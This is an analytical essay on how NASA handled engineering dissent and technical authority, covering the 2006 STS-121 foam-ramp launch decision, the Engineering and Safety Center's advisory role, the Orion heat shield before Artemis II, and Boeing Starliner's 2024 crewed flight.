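Metal brackets on the outside of the external tank held pressurization lines and a tray of electrical cables. With the tank full of very cold propellant, ice would have formed on the brackets in Florida's humid air, so NASA covered them with mounds of foam. Engineers called these 37 mounds ice-frost ramps. Workers sprayed them by hand on top of foam that a robot had already applied.

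The previous flight, STS-114, had lost a one-pound piece of foam from another hand-sprayed part, a long wind deflector called the PAL ramp. NASA removed both PAL ramps from the next tank. It also cut up a tank it had filled twice but not flown, and found cracks where thick foam lay on top of other foam. The ice-frost ramps were layered the same way, so they might shed large pieces too.

Engineers at Marshall Space Flight Center wanted much smaller ramps. NASA tried a new design, but *Reducing risk by reducing foam* (Harwood, 2006) reported that a large chunk of it blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old design lost only a little foam. Griffin, shuttle program manager Wayne Hale and other senior managers then decided to fly Discovery with the old ramps. O'Connor and Scolese opposed that decision too, weeks before they made their objections formal.

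Hale relied on the flight-testing rule that engineers should make one major change, fly it, and measure the result before making the next. Removing the PAL ramps was the largest aerodynamic change in the shuttle's 25 years of flight. Bill Gerstenmaier, who headed space flight at headquarters, added that engineers did not fully understand why the foam came off, so a new ramp might be worse than the old one.

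NASA had also kept flying in 2002 while the tank project looked for a way to fix the bipod ramp. A reporter asked Hale about this on May 31, according to the transcript in NASA's *Space Shuttle Program Update on STS-121* (2006). Hale replied that NASA had since removed the biggest hazard, and that "we were in the dark then" about why foam came off. His point about the hazard was a good one, since the piece that destroyed Columbia weighed about 1.6 pounds and the largest he knew of from an ice-frost ramp weighed 0.09 pounds. His suggestion that NASA now understood the foam loss was weaker, because two weeks later Gerstenmaier said engineers had no theory to explain why the cracked foam had not come off in larger pieces.

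### "Probable" and "catastrophic"

NASA rated hazards on a grid with three levels of severity and four of likelihood. Bergin (2006), in *NASA balancing the risk matrix*, gave the definitions, which for likelihood were roughly these:

| Likelihood | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Probable | Expected to happen in the life of the program |
| Infrequent | Could happen; controls have significant limitations or uncertainties |
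| Remote | Could happen but is not expected; controls have minor limitations |
| Improbable | Extremely unlikely; strong controls are in place |

A hazard was "catastrophic" if it could kill someone or destroy a major part of the vehicle. An accident that destroyed an empty orbiter therefore had the same severity as one that killed seven people.

"Probable/catastrophic" was the worst rating on the grid. NASA colored it red, which meant the risk was unacceptable for flight. "Infrequent/catastrophic" was yellow, which meant the program could accept the risk. The choice between the two ratings therefore affected who could approve the launch, and Hale said the argument over words and procedure lasted about six weeks.

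A shuttle board that dealt with hazards across the whole vehicle polled its members on the rating. Its chair recommended yellow, and the members for mission operations, flight crew operations, United Space Alliance and the Aerospace Corporation agreed. Johnson Space Center's engineering department and the propulsion integration group did not agree. The tank project also withheld its agreement, because it had not finished reviewing the hazard report. Marshall's engineering department and Kennedy Space Center's technical authority missed the vote.

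Hale chose red anyway. In Harwood's *Hale says no pressure due to 2010 shuttle deadline* (2006), he explained that he had rated the ramps "perhaps more dangerous than it actually is" as a reminder to keep improving the tank. He also thought a program manager should not accept this risk alone. The red rating was partly an estimate of danger and partly a way to send the decision to Griffin, so it is weak evidence that most engineers expected a disaster. It was still a serious step because, according to Harwood's *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (2006), no shuttle had ever flown with a system formally in the "unacceptable risk" category.

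### The estimates

| Quantity | Estimate | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest piece known to have come off a ramp | 0.09 pounds | Hale |
| Heaviest piece that might come off | 0.2 pounds | Hale, from a statistical analysis |
| Same | 0.23 pounds | Marshall's engineers |
| Heaviest piece the orbiter could safely take | About 0.004 pounds, not settled | Marshall's safety panel |
| Chance of more damage than the tiles could take | About 1 in 100 | Johnson's engineers |
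| Same | 1 in 75 to 1 in 400 | Hale, from memory |

Even the record of past flights was uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* gave the heaviest documented piece of foam as 0.121 pounds, a third more than Hale's figure. Hale also warned that some of the probabilities assumed a piece had already come off. Johnson's engineers thought this was reasonable because the ramps lost foam on every flight.

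Lockheed Martin, which built the tank, based its analysis on 11 flights of the newest type of tank. It counted 12 foam losses from the ramps, one of which reached the "maximum expected" weight of 0.08 pounds. Bergin reported in *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* that Marshall's safety panel rejected Lockheed Martin's view of the risk. Marshall's engineers had included older tanks, found more variation, and predicted four losses from the ramps on STS-121 alone.

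The panel also objected to the 0.08-pound limit itself, which was based on what the manufacturing process could achieve rather than what the orbiter could withstand. It warned that a tank could meet all its requirements and still cause the loss of a shuttle. Griffin's redesign relied on the technical authority to confirm that the requirements were adequate, and Marshall's panel was reporting that one of them was not.

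### The review of June 16 and 17

The Flight Readiness Review at Kennedy lasted two days. Hale said about 250 people filled the room, with more in overflow rooms. Gerstenmaier polled the review board, and all were "go" except O'Connor and Scolese. The tank project voted "go" on the understanding that NASA would redesign the ramps as soon as it could.

Other groups shared the two men's doubts. Johnson's engineers and Marshall's safety panel wanted the red rating, and the propulsion integration group wrote that a catastrophic outcome "could easily happen in the life of the program". But engineers disagreed among themselves, and Gerstenmaier said it would be wrong to describe the dispute as engineers against managers.

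O'Connor and Scolese both signed the Certificate of Flight Readiness after crossing out the printed words "I concur with proceeding with this mission". Harwood's *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (2006) reproduces what they wrote instead. Scolese remained "no go based upon potential loss of vehicle", but did not intend to appeal because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station. O'Connor was also no-go because of the risk to the vehicle, but wrote that he would not appeal Griffin's acceptance of the risk and that he concurred "with proceeding with mission", which was close to the wording he had crossed out.

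In their notes, both men said that the shuttle was not ready by the standards of their own fields, but that they would not fight Griffin's decision to accept the risk. These positions are consistent because a no-go is a recorded recommendation not to launch, which a higher official may overrule. Neither man claimed to have a veto, which is a refusal that nobody in the organization can overrule.

If Scolese had refused a waiver, his decision would have had more formal force than a no-go and been closer to a veto, although Griffin could probably have reversed it. Marshall's safety panel thought NASA needed a waiver to fly with a red risk and an open hazard report. But at the briefing after the review, a reporter suggested that no waiver was involved, and Gerstenmaier agreed. NASA had therefore asked Scolese for a position on the launch, not for permission to depart from a requirement.

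### Griffin's case for flying

Griffin gave his reasons at the same briefing, transcribed in NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006). He argued that foam from the tank could not keep the shuttle from reaching orbit, so it endangered only the return to Earth. The crew of a damaged shuttle, he said, could wait on the station for rescue. He also thought that "probable" overstated the danger. Finally, he said that a delay would push station assembly flights closer to 2010, when the government planned to retire the shuttle.

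Griffin accepted what he called "programmatic risk", the risk of losing the orbiter and with it the shuttle program, but denied that he was accepting a risk to the crew. He said that if NASA lost another shuttle, he would look for a way to shut the program down.

### How safe was the shelter plan?

Discovery was going to the space station, where its crew could take refuge if the shuttle was too damaged to return safely. Columbia's crew had no such refuge, and nobody knew how badly foam had damaged their wing. For Discovery's flight, NASA had better cameras and could inspect the heat protection in orbit. Hale said the station could support the crew for about 82 days. NASA would call for a rescue no later than about 10 days into the flight, and Atlantis could launch about 41 days after that, which left about a month to spare.

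The shelter plan also had serious weaknesses. The Return to Flight Task Group (2005), an outside body that checked NASA's preparations to resume flights, described the shelter as an uncertified last resort that exposed the stranded crew to "the distinct possibility of loss of life". It wrote that the plan was "not intended to mitigate known but unacceptable risks". A year later, Griffin used it for nearly that purpose. NASA knew about the ramps and had rated the risk unacceptable, and Griffin said that without the shelter he would have had to think harder about launching a crew.

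Nine people would have had to live on the station, including the two already there. O'Connor called this "a real stress" in Malik's *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts* (2006), and pointed out that the crew would still have to get home after reaching the station.

Atlantis would have flown with the same ramps and four more astronauts, so the risks to the two flights were not independent. If they had been, and each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of serious foam damage, the chance of damage to both shuttles would have been 1 in 10,000. But damage to Discovery would have been a reason to think that the engineers had underestimated the danger, just as NASA was preparing to launch Atlantis. O'Connor acknowledged that there would be no time to change the design and that NASA would have to hold "a big discussion" before sending the rescue crew.

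Griffin was right that foam damage was much less likely to kill this crew than Columbia's, but he went too far when he said NASA was not risking the crew at all. O'Connor more carefully described the risk of losing the crew as acceptable, and said everyone at the review had agreed on that by the end.

### Was "probable" an overstatement?

Griffin pointed out that 114 shuttle flights had used these ramps and that the ramps had caused neither of the two shuttle losses. He had trouble believing that they would probably cause one in the next 16 flights.

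The arithmetic supports him about the word. If Johnson's estimate of 1 in 100 is per flight, the chance of at least one such event in 16 flights is about 15 percent. Hale's range gives between 4 and 19 percent. Those odds are worrying, but few people would say they expected the event. Over 100 flights, however, a 1 in 100 risk per flight gives a 63 percent chance of at least one event, and Harwood reported that the engineers' rating applied to a period of about that length.

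Griffin's use of the flight record was less convincing. Even with a 1 in 100 risk on every flight, the shuttle would have had a 32 percent chance of completing 114 flights without a loss, so the record could not rule out the engineers' estimate. The tank project had made a similar argument from 112 flights in October 2002. Such an argument had also just failed for the PAL ramps, which had what NASA later called "an excellent flight history" before one of them shed a pound of foam. Hale himself had warned in May against assuming that foam would stay on because nobody had seen it come off.

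The models predicted more foam loss than NASA had seen in flight. Griffin took this as a sign that the models were conservative, but he admitted it was also a "red flag" about how little NASA understood. He argued that NASA had to fly to learn more, although under the shuttle's traditional burden of proof the same uncertainty would have been a reason to wait.

Hale made a different argument, that the ramps' risk on any one flight was consistent with the shuttle's overall risk, which he put at about 1 in 100. But if one kind of ramp was as dangerous as he thought the whole vehicle was, it either made up most of the total risk or roughly doubled it.

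### Schedule pressure again

Griffin brought up schedule pressure himself. He did not want to be more cautious than he thought necessary in 2006 and then have to fly six missions in the last year. He said O'Connor and Scolese were "not paid to worry about schedule risk 4 years in the future".

This was schedule pressure, since a deadline helped persuade Griffin to fly with a defect that everyone wanted to fix. But he stated it openly, alongside the objections, so others could judge it. After Columbia, senior managers had denied to the Board that there was undue pressure. Griffin also had a safety reason for caring about the schedule, because a crowded final year could have put later managers in the position of those who had cleared Columbia.

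NASA may not have needed to save much time. Hale told CBS that he felt "very low schedule pressure" and that NASA could finish the station by 2010 with a comfortable margin. Sixteen flights between July 2006 and the end of 2010 would average about 3.6 a year, and a six-month delay would have raised that to 4. Griffin's position is stronger if the delay had no clear end. Gerstenmaier hoped to have new ramps by the end of the year, but the last design had just failed, and Hale expected the final version to be six or eight tanks away.

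### Why the two men stopped at no-go

O'Connor explained that a dissent at the review would normally have led to another meeting with a higher official. This time Griffin had attended the review and formally accepted the risk there. "He was the appeal level," O'Connor said. Nobody at NASA ranked above Griffin, so the two men could have gone further only by taking the dispute outside the agency or resigning.

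They did not think the danger justified that. O'Connor considered the risk "just barely" unacceptable, and said he would not "lie down in the flame trench" over it or give up his badge. (The flame trench carries a rocket's exhaust away from the launch pad.) Scolese thought NASA had enough ways to protect the crew. In their joint *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*, O'Connor and Scolese (2006) wrote that they still wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before the flight, but that the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open".

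The Los Angeles Times reported that O'Connor also said he had voted no-go partly to make sure the decision went up to Griffin. Griffin already knew about the ramps, which he had discussed with both men that spring. But the vote made it harder for the program to treat the ramps as an ordinary accepted risk, and Griffin had to take responsibility for them in front of everyone at the review. The drawback of voting no-go to get a decision made at the right level is that an Administrator may find it harder to tell when officials mean that the shuttle must not fly.

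### The flight and its outcome

Discovery lifted off on July 4, 2006, and landed safely on July 17. NASA reported that the crew had met all the mission's objectives and that removing the PAL ramps had reduced the danger from debris. In May 2007, after two more shuttle flights, NASA still described the redesign of the ice-frost ramps as work in progress. This lends some support to Griffin's worry about an open-ended delay, but it also shows how a temporary acceptance of risk can become prolonged.

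The safe landing is almost no evidence of whether Griffin was right. If Hale's worst figure, 1 in 75, was correct, Discovery would have escaped serious foam damage almost 99 times out of 100, and if the risk was 1 in 400, more than 99 times out of 100. The outcome was consistent with both estimates. Losing Discovery would likewise not have proved that the decision was reckless.

It is fairer to judge Griffin by what NASA knew in June 2006, what else it could have done, and how honestly he described the risk. He heard the objections in full and explained his reasons in public, but he relied too much on the flight record and overstated the crew's safety. Treating the landing as proof that he was right would repeat the mistake that made foam loss seem ordinary before Columbia. Engineers could learn much more from pictures showing when foam came off the ramps and how large the pieces were.

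### Two readings of the decision

STS-121 can be read as proof that dissent now reached the top of NASA. During Columbia's flight, the engineers' request for pictures had been stopped several levels below the Administrator. In 2006, Administrator Michael Griffin listened to engineers argue for two days, and NASA posted the certificate with both handwritten notes on its website. Launch director Mike Leinbach, who had attended these reviews since the early 1990s, thought people spoke their minds more freely at this one than at any other. Griffin later cited the case as an example of NASA's governance working well. In the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Chief Betting on Safe Shuttle Liftoff*, John Logsdon, who had served on the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, said the dissenters "were doing their jobs" and called Griffin's decision "rather courageous".

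Most of this praise came from managers who had supported the launch, and it is complicated by Charles Camarda's removal as head of engineering at Johnson on June 26, nine days after the review. The Associated Press reported in *Shuttle Crew in Florida for Launch* (2006) that he had praised colleagues for voicing doubts about the flight. In an e-mail described in Pearlman's *NASA JSC's Head of Engineering Re-Assigned Days Before STS-121 Launch* (2006), Camarda objected to how the center chose its future leaders and wrote that he had refused to give up his place on the Mission Management Team. In *Statement to the Press by Charles Camarda*, he supported the engineers' position on the launch but attributed his removal to a disagreement with the center's director over "management style". He also said that NASA had assured him he would still serve on the team. Engineers at Johnson could easily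 have concluded from the timing that NASA had punished him for dissent, although this evidence does not establish that it did.

The decision can equally be read as proof that the technical authority had no veto. "Advisors advise," Griffin told reporters, describing everything he had heard from the engineering and safety organizations as advice. He said that if NASA flew only when everyone agreed, it would not need an Administrator. The Board had left open what would happen if an independent authority could not verify launch readiness, and here the Administrator launched anyway. Griffin also came to the dispute partly committed, because he had approved the old ramps that spring and the tank was on the launch pad by June.

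Both readings are correct, since officials can have a hearing without having a veto. But O'Connor and Scolese never tested the limits of a no-go. They objected to the risk to the vehicle and agreed that the crew could come home. If they had instead written that the crew faced an unacceptable risk, Griffin could still have overruled them, but he could no longer have told the public that everyone agreed the astronauts would be safe.

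## The NASA Engineering and Safety Center and the capacity to check

Scolese and O'Connor had good grounds for objecting to STS-121 because engineers at Marshall and Johnson had made their own estimates of the danger from foam. If the two men had seen only Lockheed Martin's figures, they would have found a no-go much harder to justify.

Technical capacity is the ability to produce one's own evidence. It requires skilled people, access to data and laboratories, and enough money and time to use them. Authority is the power to approve or refuse. In October 2002, O'Connor had some authority but only a flawed estimate of the foam risk. If an engineer has a sound test result but no authority, program managers can read the result and proceed despite it.

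The NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC) was meant to give NASA the capacity to check its programs' technical work. It tests and analyzes technical problems independently of the programs, but it does not approve or forbid anything.

### Origin, money and staff

O'Keefe announced the center in July 2003, about six weeks before the Board published its report, and it opened that November. NASA based it at Langley Research Center in Virginia, away from the centers that ran the shuttle. Its first director, Ralph Roe, had managed the shuttle's vehicle engineering office during Columbia's last flight.

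The center's core funding comes from headquarters, not from the programs it examines. NASA first provided it through the safety office and later moved the center to the chief engineer's office. The center is now part of a budget line called Agency Technical Authority, which also pays for headquarters work on engineering, safety and health. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) proposed cutting that line by 65 percent, from $196.1 million in 2024 to $69.6 million. Under the proposal, NASA planned to "significantly reduce and restructure" the center.

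Congress was more generous, giving the larger account that contains this line $3.0 billion for 2026, only about 4 percent less than in 2024 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). But that account also covers lawyers, security guards and building maintenance, so the total does not show how much the center received.

The center's small permanent staff includes senior engineers who lead assessments, representatives at NASA's other centers, and the technical fellows from Griffin's redesign. For most of its history, the center has also had an astronaut as its link to the crews. Its director, Tim Wilson, explained in NASA's *Astronauts’ Perspectives on NESC Contributions to Mission Safety and Success* (2026) that the people the center works to protect "should have a seat at the table". By then the center had done nearly 1,400 assessments in 22 years, or a little over 60 a year.

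The small staff of the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC) relies on borrowed people and laboratories, mostly from NASA's centers. The NESC therefore also depends on a second budget line, which keeps the centers' skills and test equipment ready for use. NASA proposed to cut that line from $892.2 million to $550.7 million, and to $376.9 million the year after. In May 2026, however, Isaacman promised to fund the centers' most important capabilities whether or not a current mission needed them (*A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman*, 2026). If NASA does this, the NESC will still have experts to borrow.

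### How an assessment works

1. Somebody asks for help. Any NASA employee can do this, as can a program, a technical authority or someone outside the agency, and the center can also start work on its own.
2. The center's review board, made up of its own senior engineers, decides whether to accept. The program concerned does not have to agree.
3. The board appoints a leader, who plans the work and picks a team from NASA's centers, companies and universities.
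4. The team collects data and runs its own tests or calculations. It usually needs the program's drawings, flight records and sometimes hardware.
5. The team writes up its findings and recommendations. Other experts review the draft, and the review board has to approve it. Reports have a section for alternative viewpoints, where a member who disagrees can explain why.
6. The report goes to whoever asked for it and to the organizations responsible for the problem. They do not have to follow the recommendations.

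Mark Vande Hei, the center's current astronaut liaison, once asked it how risky a battery hazard was and whether NASA could accept the risk. He knew that NASA could fix the hazard at a price. One of the center's technical fellows helped him understand how risky the batteries were. The managers and technical authorities who must sign off on a flight decide whether to accept the risk.

The center's findings are advice. They can carry more force when a technical authority uses them as the reason for refusing a waiver, or when they support a formal dissent.

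### Advice taken, ignored and rejected

The rescue plan for the last shuttle flight shows what an assessment can add. If the shuttle had been damaged on STS-121, its crew could have waited on the space station for Atlantis. When Atlantis flew the final mission, STS-135, in July 2011, the other orbiters had retired and none could rescue its crew. Patrick Forrester, then the center's astronaut liaison, and Nancy Currie, an astronaut and one of its principal engineers, assessed other ways of getting the crew home. "We came up with the plan," Forrester recalled in NASA's article. If Atlantis was too damaged to land, the crew would stay on the station and return in Russian Soyuz capsules.

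With the Soyuz plan, managers no longer had to choose between canceling the flight and launching a crew without a backup. Forrester was describing his own work, though, and it is unclear from his account how much of the plan managers had already settled.

Roe had less success in 2005. Before the first flight after Columbia, NASA was building more than 20 computer models to predict the danger from debris. Seven members of the outside group that checked NASA's preparations wrote in an annex to its report that the work initially lacked the usual safeguards, such as written requirements, agreed ways of validating the results, and outside review (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005, *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*). Roe formally asked for a pause so that experts could evaluate the finished models, but according to the annex his request "was ignored".

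The debris models depended on one another. One set predicted when foam would come off, and others predicted how it would behave in the airflow, where it would go, whether the orbiter's heat protection could withstand the impact, and how any damage would affect re-entry. An error at the start would carry through to the end. If each of five estimates were too low by a factor of 1.5 and the errors multiplied, the final estimate would be too low by a factor of 7.6.

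The center and other organizations later did limited peer reviews. Crippen and colleagues found that the center had mainly checked whether each model's output could feed into the next. It had not worked out how likely any combined result was, so managers still could not tell how much to trust it.

The seven members do not name the person who ignored Roe, but they describe a program whose official launch date was nearly always a few months away, which made any pause look like a serious delay. The shuttle was grounded for two and a half years, which would have been long enough for a proper review if NASA had planned one from the start.

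The center recommended replacing three reinforced carbon-carbon wing panels whose protective coating had deteriorated before Discovery flew STS-120 in October 2007. Shuttle managers discussed the recommendation at the Flight Readiness Review, judged the risk acceptable and launched on October 23 with the old panels. Discovery returned safely. Charles Camarda, the former astronaut whom NASA had removed as Johnson's head of engineering in 2006, has remained critical of how the agency cleared such panels. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026), he wrote that a tool engineers had used to predict how damage to the panels would grow later turned out to be "nonconservative", meaning that it could understate the danger.

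### The Orion heat shield

Orion, the capsule that carries astronauts around the Moon in NASA's Artemis program, first made the trip without a crew, on Artemis I in late 2022. Its heat shield is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away in a controlled way as the capsule re-enters the atmosphere. When Artemis I returned, inspectors found more than 100 places where charred material had broken off, sometimes leaving holes over an inch deep. In May 2024, the NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) listed the heat shield among several problems that posed "significant risks to the safety of the crew".

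The center assembled a team from inside and outside NASA to help the Orion program find the cause. Team members led or supported work on material tests, computer analysis, inspection methods and alternative heat shields, according to NASA's *NESC Assists in Heatshield Investigation*. They also contributed to the fault tree, a chart of every possible cause that investigators work through and rule out. NASA later gave awards to center staff who led the fault-tree work and studied how Avcoat produces gas.

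Investigators concluded that the Avcoat was not permeable enough, so gas that formed inside it during re-entry could not escape and cracked the char. The shield for the first crewed flight, Artemis II, had the same weakness. NASA considered replacing it with the more permeable one intended for Artemis III, or flying around the Moon without a crew again. In December 2024 it decided to keep the shield and bring Orion down more steeply, which would shorten the heating.

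The center helped to investigate, but the public record does not show whether it agreed that the shield was safe enough for a crew. NASA's account of the center's work includes no verdict on flying, and Camarda complained that the public version of the center's three-volume report was almost entirely redacted.

An independent review team, set up in April 2024 under Paul Hill, a former director of mission operations, also endorsed the decision. In *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*, Hill described the team as unanimous, although two members had at first opposed flying the shield as built. He said the depth of NASA's testing had persuaded the team. Camarda explained the unanimity differently, saying the team's leader had told members early on that the report would contain no dissenting opinions. If that is right, the unanimity is weaker evidence for the decision than it appears.

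### The disagreement before Artemis II

On January 8, 2026, Isaacman invited Camarda and another former astronaut, Danny Olivas, to question the heat shield engineers at headquarters. Isaacman said at the start that he had accepted the decision to fly, so the meeting was more a chance to persuade the critics than for them to change the outcome. Camarda objected that neither he nor the center could present their own findings. Berger (2026), who attended as a reporter, described Camarda in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* as "sparring regularly with the presenters" and thanking NASA's leaders near the end for letting him have his say.

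Camarda's main technical objection was to a program called the Crack Indicator Tool. Engineers had calibrated it on samples four to six inches across, and he did not think it could predict how a curved shield 16.5 feet wide would break up. He compared it to Crater, the equation that engineers had used far outside the range of its test data during Columbia's flight.

Camarda also cited the center's own data to argue against NASA's plan. He wrote that a chart in the first volume of the center's report showed that 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large pieces had come off in about the first four minutes of re-entry. NASA blamed a later part of the flight, so he expected that a new path "would do little to prevent spallation", the breaking off of chunks.

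Besides predicting cracks, NASA's engineers ran what they called "what if we're wrong" tests, in which they heated the composite structure beneath the Avcoat as if whole blocks were missing. The exposures lasted from ten seconds to ten minutes, longer than the expected heating on Artemis II. The engineers concluded that Orion would hold together and the crew would survive. These tests addressed uncertainty better than the argument from past flights in October 2002, because they covered the case in which the prediction failed. Camarda dismissed this work as a "torch test". Olivas, who had been reluctant to fly on Orion, said after the meeting that he now would.

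### What the flight showed

Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon and landed on April 10, 2026. NASA (2026) found that its heat shield had lost fewer and smaller pieces than Artemis I's, and that this was consistent with the agency's ground tests. The comparison below uses figures from Berger and from Ars Technica's *It turns out that Orion’s much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026).

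| | Artemis I | Artemis II |
|---|---|---|
| Places where char broke off | More than 100 | About nine |
| Time under heating | 14 minutes | 8 minutes (planned) |
| Distance Orion could travel after re-entry began | 4,800 nautical miles | 1,775 nautical miles |

The shorter range was the price of the new path, because it left NASA fewer places to land if the weather turned bad.

The result counts heavily against Camarda's prediction. If the early losses had continued as before, Artemis II would probably have lost dozens of pieces in the first few minutes. The comparison is rough, because the two paths were similar for only the first two and a half minutes and his percentage did not include small pieces, but the gap between dozens and nine is large.

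Artemis II is better evidence about the decision to fly than the safe landing of STS-121 was, because engineers had predicted how the heat shield would behave and could inspect it afterward. It does not prove that they could have predicted the worst case. Hill, who announced the figure of nine as a member of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, had endorsed the flight beforehand, but Navy divers' photographs of the shield support the general finding.

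### Can a program bypass the center?

Because the center advises without authority, managers can ignore it, as they did in 2005, or hear it out and fly anyway, as they did in 2007. They did not have to prove the center wrong in either case.

Supporters can reply that programs call in the center earlier because it has no veto. A manager who takes a half-understood problem to an office that can stop the launch may lose control of the schedule, whereas the center provides free expertise and leaves the decision with the program. Vande Hei said he had seen the space station program call on the center repeatedly. Butch Wilmore, a former liaison, wanted the center involved when he became commander of Boeing's Starliner, and it later helped investigate the spacecraft's propulsion trouble.

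This is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from an article the center published about itself, which quotes astronauts who had worked with it. Nobody has compared the center with a similar body that had a veto. The Navy's SUBSAFE program also suggests that a veto need not keep problems hidden, because program managers there must present their evidence.

Being called in early can also make the center less independent. On Orion, its staff helped find the cause of the damage and peer-reviewed some of the analysis. They had good access to the data, but they were partly checking an investigation they were part of. Camarda thought they also lacked money for significant testing of their own, and wondered whether some were afraid to speak up.

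The center's place in NASA may now make it harder for its engineers to challenge decisions about Orion. Amit Kshatriya was among the leaders who weighed the alternatives to flying the Artemis II heat shield. Since May 2026 he has also been chief engineer, whose office oversees the center. If the center's engineers had doubts about a later Orion flight, they might have to tell their superior that a decision he had supported was wrong.

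## Technical authority over commercially owned spacecraft and the Starliner return

NASA owned the shuttle, so when its engineers refused a waiver, the agency could redesign the part itself. Boeing owns Starliner and sells NASA flights on it. The capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024 and came back without them.

The shuttle retired in 2011. Three years later NASA awarded Boeing $4.2 billion and SpaceX $2.6 billion to develop two different capsules, so that crews could still reach the station if one had to stop flying. The contracts were fixed-price, so each company pays for its own overruns. Boeing's extra costs on Starliner had passed $2 billion by 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

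### What NASA gives up when it buys a ride

Under these contracts, NASA was to rely more on "insight", which lets its engineers look at a company's data and watch its tests, and less on "oversight", which lets them direct the work or hold it up until they approve it.

Investigators later wrote that in the early years NASA teams "were prohibited from providing feedback during key design phases" and could not insist that Boeing resolve the comments they did submit. They attributed the ban partly to Space Act Agreements, the partnership deals NASA used before the 2014 contracts, in a passage that Zimmerman reproduces in *NASA on Starliner*.

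NASA regained some control through certification. A commercial capsule must meet NASA's requirements before it can start regular crew flights, and Starliner needed an interim certification for its crewed test. Under the agency's general rules, the technical authorities could still refuse to waive a requirement they owned, decline to concur in a risk to the crew, or vote no-go at a readiness review. But they could not simply order Boeing to change a seal. If they refused, Boeing could fix the capsule at its own expense, or NASA could decline to fly it.

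This made refusing easier in one way than it had been with the shuttle, because Boeing would pay for most of the extra work. But NASA also wanted two working capsules, and a company that kept losing money might drop out. SpaceNews reported speculation in 2024 that Boeing would do so. NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which managed both contracts, therefore had a reason to protect its weaker supplier.

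Zimmerman does not blame the contracts. SpaceX had the same freedom and has flown crews since 2020, so he would have NASA stop buying from Boeing instead of supervising every company more closely. SpaceX's record shows that a fixed-price contract can produce a working capsule, but that doesn't help a buyer who cannot tell whether a capsule works before putting people in it. The investigators found that NASA lacked the data to fully understand what Boeing had qualified.

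### The decision to launch

Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier flights, which carried no crew. In December 2019, a clock error made the spacecraft fire its thrusters far too often, and ten failed. Three more failed in May 2022. In a letter to NASA staff, Isaacman criticized the inquiries into both flights for often stopping at the immediate cause or accepting a problem as an "unexplained anomaly" (quoted in NASASpaceflight, 2026).

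Ground tests before the 2019 flight had also shown Boeing that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualified limits. NASA still accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", according to the investigators quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*.

The first attempt to launch the crew, on May 6, 2024, ended when a valve on the Atlas V rocket malfunctioned. After the rocket returned to its hangar, Boeing found a small leak of helium, which pressurizes Starliner's propulsion system. The suspected source was a rubber seal the size of a shirt button. Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, said that the seal could fail completely and leak 100 times faster without making the flight unsafe, according to AIAA's *Helium Leak Presents No Safety Threat to Boeing’s Starliner Capsule* (2024).

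Stich also argued that the leak was isolated. The other seals were holding, and he said an analysis supported the view that there was no "common-cause failure mode", a single fault that affects several parts. In remarks reported by SpaceNews, Mark Nappi, Boeing's manager for Starliner, called the leak "really not a safety-of-flight issue", the same phrase shuttle managers had used about foam.

The flight proved Stich wrong about the other seals. Seven of Starliner's eight helium manifolds, the branches that distribute the gas, leaked during the mission. The most probable cause was that the seal material could not withstand the oxidizer, according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026). That cause would be shared by all the seals. If each of the other seven manifolds had instead had an independent one-in-eight chance of leaking, the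 chance of at least six leaking would have been about 1 in 42,000.

While studying the leak, engineers reviewed the rest of the propulsion system and found what Stich called a "design vulnerability". If two neighboring "doghouses", the housings that hold the thrusters, failed in a certain way, Starliner could not make the burn that brings it out of orbit. Investigators later described what appears to be the same flaw, saying that the capsule did not meet NASA's requirement that it be able to make that burn after any two failures. The flaw dated from early development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch.

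Technical authority exists to deal with cases in which a spacecraft does not meet a requirement. SpaceNews reported that a readiness review on May 29 approved plans for dealing with both the leak and the vulnerability, and NASA announced that its teams and Boeing's had polled "go". Technical authorities routinely take part in these reviews. If any of them objected, the objection did not stop the approval.

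Starliner was within six months of a scheduled launch date for 41 of the 60 months before the flight. The shuttle program had worked under the same kind of rolling deadline before its return to flight in 2005. Isaacman's letter also cites witnesses who believed that the program's management "could only succeed if Starliner launched".

### Five thrusters

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams lifted off aboard Starliner on June 5, 2024. As they approached the station the next day, the capsule's software shut down five rear thrusters out of its 28 maneuvering thrusters. Starliner could no longer move forward, and its orientation was hard to control. According to R&D World, controllers in Houston told Wilmore to take his hands off the controls, and they reset the thrusters remotely. They recovered four of the five, and the capsule docked.

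The investigators approved of the decision to continue the docking approach. Backing away to try again, or returning directly to Earth, could have worsened the thruster problems while the crew depended on the thrusters.

NASA had expected to bring the astronauts home after about eight days. Instead, the date kept moving.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 14 | Planned landing date passes with Starliner still docked |
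| July 25 | Nappi says he is "very confident" in the capsule for the crew's return |
| July 27 | Engineers fire 27 of the 28 thrusters in short bursts at the station |
| Early August | NASA acknowledges that the crew might come home on SpaceX's Crew Dragon |
| August 14 | Officials say they have no consensus |
| August 24 | NASA decides to bring Starliner back empty |
| September 6 | Starliner undocks |

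Preliminary results from the July 27 test were encouraging enough that NASA (2024) still described it as preparation for the crew's return aboard Starliner. But short thruster firings at the station did not show how the thrusters would behave after the heavy use of departure and re-entry.

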